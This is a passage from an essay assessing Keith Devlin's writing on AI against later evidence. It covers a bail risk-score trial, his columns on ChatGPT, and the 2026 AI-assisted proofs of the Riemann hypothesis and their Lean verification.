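Here FP and TN are the shares of false positives and true negatives in each half. Releases followed by a new crime can be observed directly, so adding the change in their share to the change in FP gives the change in total errors, even though the total remains unknown.

The interim data covered 1,891 cases. Judges agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 70% when they did not, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported that the trial's final results also showed little effect. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. Their best guess was that the score separated risky from safe people poorly, and that bail deterred only about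 one person in twenty anyway. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of similar research, likewise concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

The judges here showed little sign of the seduction Devlin feared. They went against the advice in about a quarter of cases, mostly by being more lenient. They were probably right to do so, because following the formula alone would have meant more unnecessary bail. In the 2025 version of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same problem when they gave the formula's inputs to Llama 3, a language model already old by late 2026. These results favor human judges over two weak competitors but don't show how judges would compare with a strong one.

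Whether the judge or the formula decides better overall depends on how bad it is to demand bail from a safe person compared with releasing someone who commits a new crime. In the trial, the judge did clearly better when the first error counted at least 1.78 times as much as the second. The data were inconclusive at lower ratios, and the formula did not clearly win at any ratio tested. No experiment can determine the right ratio, because it depends on how a community weighs liberty against safety. Counting errors also cannot resolve the objection that a defendant is owed a human judge even when a machine would make fewer mistakes.

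## Devlin's later columns and the record of language models

Devlin has written a column for the Mathematical Association of America since 1996. In 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had made large language models famous, he wrote there about the partnership between people and machines, which his 2015 essay leaves out.

### From paperclip eyebrows to ChatGPT

Devlin (2023), in *Does AI Pose a Threat to Mathematics Education?*, explained ChatGPT's appeal much as he had explained the robot's. People are "hard-wired", he wrote, to ascribe understanding to anything that interacts with them in language. He also objected to the name "artificial intelligence". A red car is a kind of car, but counterfeit money is not a kind of money, because it lacks the right connection to a society and its financial system. Devlin thought machine intelligence was related to human intelligence as counterfeit money is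 to money. He wished engineers had found new words for what they built, as happened with the bicycle, which nobody calls an artificial horse.

The comparison shows how a thing can look right without being right, but it works better for minds than for answers. A shopkeeper loses money by accepting a forged banknote, but a correct proof is still correct if a program wrote it.

Devlin did not want people to avoid such systems. He compared them to his car and bicycle, which do some things better than his legs but expose him to risks he would not face on foot. He wrote that people and AI systems are different, that neither is better, and that the benefit comes from using the technology "in a symbiotic way".

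A month later, in *When Patterns Mislead*, Devlin (2023) discussed a test in which staff at the software company Wolfram Research connected ChatGPT to Wolfram Alpha, a program that calculates answers to mathematical questions. Together they scored 96% on a Maths A-level paper, part of the exam that British pupils take at eighteen, while ChatGPT alone had scored 43%. Devlin concluded that the exam tested too little of what it takes to use mathematics. The result is good evidence for joining a language model to a tool that makes up for its weaknesses, but it is no evidence for partnership with people, because the test combined two programs.

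In the same column, Devlin renewed his 2015 warning. He feared that an appearance of intelligence would tempt societies into letting AI systems perform, on their own, tasks that require real intelligence. He thought this was already happening in the legal system.

In his July 2023 column *ChatGPT*, Devlin wrote that the "intelligence" in a conversation with the program "lies with us". Users make up for many of its errors without noticing, as people do when they talk to one another. He therefore said that such systems provide intelligence augmentation, and set autonomous AI aside as a separate topic.

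To test this, Devlin asked ChatGPT for the ten most influential set theorists of the past seventy years. He agreed with six of the names. The other four had done their work before the period began, and the list omitted Robert Solovay, who in Devlin's view had dominated the field for many years. Devlin noticed these problems because set theory had been his own subject, but a novice would have had no way to spot them. He concluded that a language model is a useful tool for someone who knows the subject and "a recipe for disaster" for someone who does not. This agrees with the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, in which people gained from a machine's advice mainly when their own judgment was better than the machine's.

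In the essay, a crude robot can fool people because of what they bring to the encounter. What people bring also lets a crude program help them in the columns, as long as they know enough to correct it.

### Symbols without meaning

Devlin argued most fully for the partnership in his March 2024 column on AI and mathematical research. He recalled his aim in the 1980s, that AI should complement human intelligence and "not replace it", and gave a reason why language models would not replace mathematicians.

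Devlin argued that mathematics is a tower of abstractions built on the physical and social world. For most of history, people used numbers only for amounts of particular things, as we still do with "4 dollars and 90 cents". Mathematicians took about three centuries to turn these into modern pure numbers, and they have since built far more abstract structures on top. Students climb the tower from the bottom, so the concepts they learn keep a meaning connected to the world, even after the students stop noticing it. A language model starts at the top, with written mathematics, and finds patterns in the symbols.

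Devlin compared a language model to a clock, which has no concept of time although its owner can read the time from it. He praised the linguist Emily Bender's phrase "stochastic parrot" for a program that strings likely words together without regard to meaning. He also repeated that people understand how these models work "down to the fine detail", the premise that Kleinberg and Mullainathan had contradicted in the Edge collection.

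The column contains three forecasts, which he hedged to different degrees:

- Language models would probably give mathematicians valuable help with major open problems, and soon.
- The Riemann hypothesis might be a problem that people can solve and AI cannot, though he noted that nobody could prove such a claim.
- A model might produce an original theorem, but this was "perhaps highly unlikely".

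Devlin's *INDEX-MathValues* lists his columns up to December 2025, and none after March 2024 is mainly about AI. The results of 2026 therefore test his views as of early 2024, which may have since changed.

### Help with open problems

In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Baker (2026) reports using AI to prove new theorems, write software, prepare teaching notes and proofread exams, which is close to the help Devlin had in mind.

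In other cases, language models did much more than help. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, used its language model Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a polynomial mapping can be reversed. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, a colleague suggested the problem, and the model worked on it during the football World Cup final. Several independent mathematicians verified the disproof.

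### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a simple version. It compares the number of primes up to n with the number there would be on average if each whole number x above 1 had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime. The hypothesis says that the two figures never differ by much more than the square root of n. For n = 1,000,000, the expected number is about 78,630 and the true number is 78,498, a difference of roughly 130, while the square root of n is 1,000.

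On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. He released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, but no ordinary paper. He first said that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this figure a joke, and that the true length is about 60,000 pages.

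Volunteers checked the code within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they had to establish:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
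3. The code proves that exact statement and not one that merely resembles it. Two independent comparison tools confirmed this.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs by different programmers accepted the proof, including two that come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The proof is correct. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks on all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

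Credit for finding it is harder to assign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account at length. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

One of his examples starts from an older argument by Sergei Stepanov, which works in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov builds a polynomial in which every solution he wants to count is a repeated root. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repetitions, so if each solution occurs at least m times, there are at most D/m solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated roots by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. The new proof imitates repetition with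 a chain of operations called theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum of length X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge thought this one line would astonish other mathematicians.

Gary Marcus, another contributor to the Edge collection, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. An earlier attempt gives him some support. Anthropic reported in August that Claude had tried and failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis but had found a related result by accident. Scientific American judged at the time, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. But the two attempts are a poor test of Marcus's claim, because important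 mathematics appeared between them. Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof begins with an OpenAI announcement of 6 October.

Devlin's suggestion about the Riemann hypothesis has turned out to be wrong on any ordinary reading. Someone could defend it by requiring AI to solve the problem without human help, but people had failed to solve it without AI for 167 years. Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page attempt on the same day as Alpöge. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes how about ninety people and their coding agents checked Masullo's attempt, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

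Devlin made a better guess in the column when he named the Riemann hypothesis as another problem on which models might help mathematicians. That fits the early part of Alpöge's story quite well. Few people guessed better. Mowshowitz notes that as late as July 2026, forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus pointed to a solution in the 2040s.

### Hundreds of results from single prompts

OpenAI's October 2026 results fit the picture of an assistant much less well. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with this release, in which most results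 came from a single prompt.

Devlin had imagined one such result, which he called "ChatGPT-7's Theorem" and which a model would find by noticing a connection in the literature that people had missed. Of his forecasts, this one failed most clearly. As recently as August 2026, Schneier and Rafi (2026) wrote in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. Two months later, that claim had become very hard to defend for proving theorems.

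The release leaves some room for human guidance. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) puts the number of problems given to the model at about 4,000, so it made progress on fewer than one in ten. A prompt alone usually failed, though human mathematicians had not solved those problems either. The Riemann proof suggests what an expert can add in such cases. Where the prompt succeeded, the people involved had chosen the question but had done little or none of the proving, which is a weak form of intelligence augmentation.

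Devlin also expected a model's errors to matter less in mathematics than elsewhere, because mathematicians can detect them. So far he has been mostly right. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Aaronson observed in November that several AI results had been retracted, but none that had a Lean proof. However, Lean checks only the code, not the prose beside it. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof of an earlier OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof, so a reader could study the written proof carefully and learn nothing about why the checked one works.

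### Correct proofs and understanding

When Devlin wrote that the intelligence "lies with us", he was describing people who read fluent text and charitably fill in what it lacks. That explanation does not work for a proof in Lean, because the checking program does not fill gaps and rejects any invalid step, however plausible it looks. The Riemann proof was therefore not a product of the habit that makes people see life in a pair of paperclip eyebrows.

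Devlin's clock comparison also fails. He described language models as a fancy kind of clock that reports the current state of human knowledge on the internet, but the internet contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to report.

Yet a correct proof does not establish that the model understood it. Lean accepts a valid proof whether a person reached it through deep insight or a program reached it by shuffling symbols. Devlin can still maintain that models have no understanding in his sense, which requires a history of perceiving the world and acting in it, but he can no longer use that claim to predict what they will fail to prove. Either models have picked up something like meaning from text alone, or original mathematics needs less meaning than he supposed, and the proofs are compatible with both explanations.

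Devlin's 2023 columns are a better guide to what happened. In them he complained that a language model has no notion of truth and that users must provide the "reality check". He also expected many more pairings like the one with Wolfram Alpha, in which a specialised system covers what the language model lacks. Lean is such a system, and it now does much of the checking that he assigned to people. Marcus points out that the Riemann proof relied heavily on Lean and on Mathlib, whose two million lines took a large community years to write. He adds that such checking is difficult outside mathematics. No program can check a jury's verdict this way, so success in mathematics is weak evidence about the decisions that worried Devlin in 2015.

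People, meanwhile, had a theorem they could trust but not explain. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein soon published a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, but its draft of 22 November leaves the central inequality unproved and makes it depend on thirteen further hypotheses. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University wrote a 73-page account that lists the steps taken on trust. By 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne could give a talk on the proof in Cambridge. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a crowd of hundreds of mathematicians.

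In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, so the Lean code should not be called a proof. Devlin had considered a related definition in a 2019 column: proofs are stories that convince suitably qualified people that a statement is true. The code convinced such people, but it is hardly a story. The philosophers' complaint is a reasonable one about what mathematicians want from a proof, but it does not affect whether the theorem is true.

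It also suggests a new version of complementarity, in which machines prove and people understand. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", the work of explaining a result and finding the right proof of it. But people already share that work with machines, since Claude helped to write both the shortened proof and Adriazola's account. Tao calls AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed", because AI tends to dwell on trivialities and hurry past the interesting parts. One would expect this fault in a program that handles symbols without knowing what they mean, but many human lecturers have it too.
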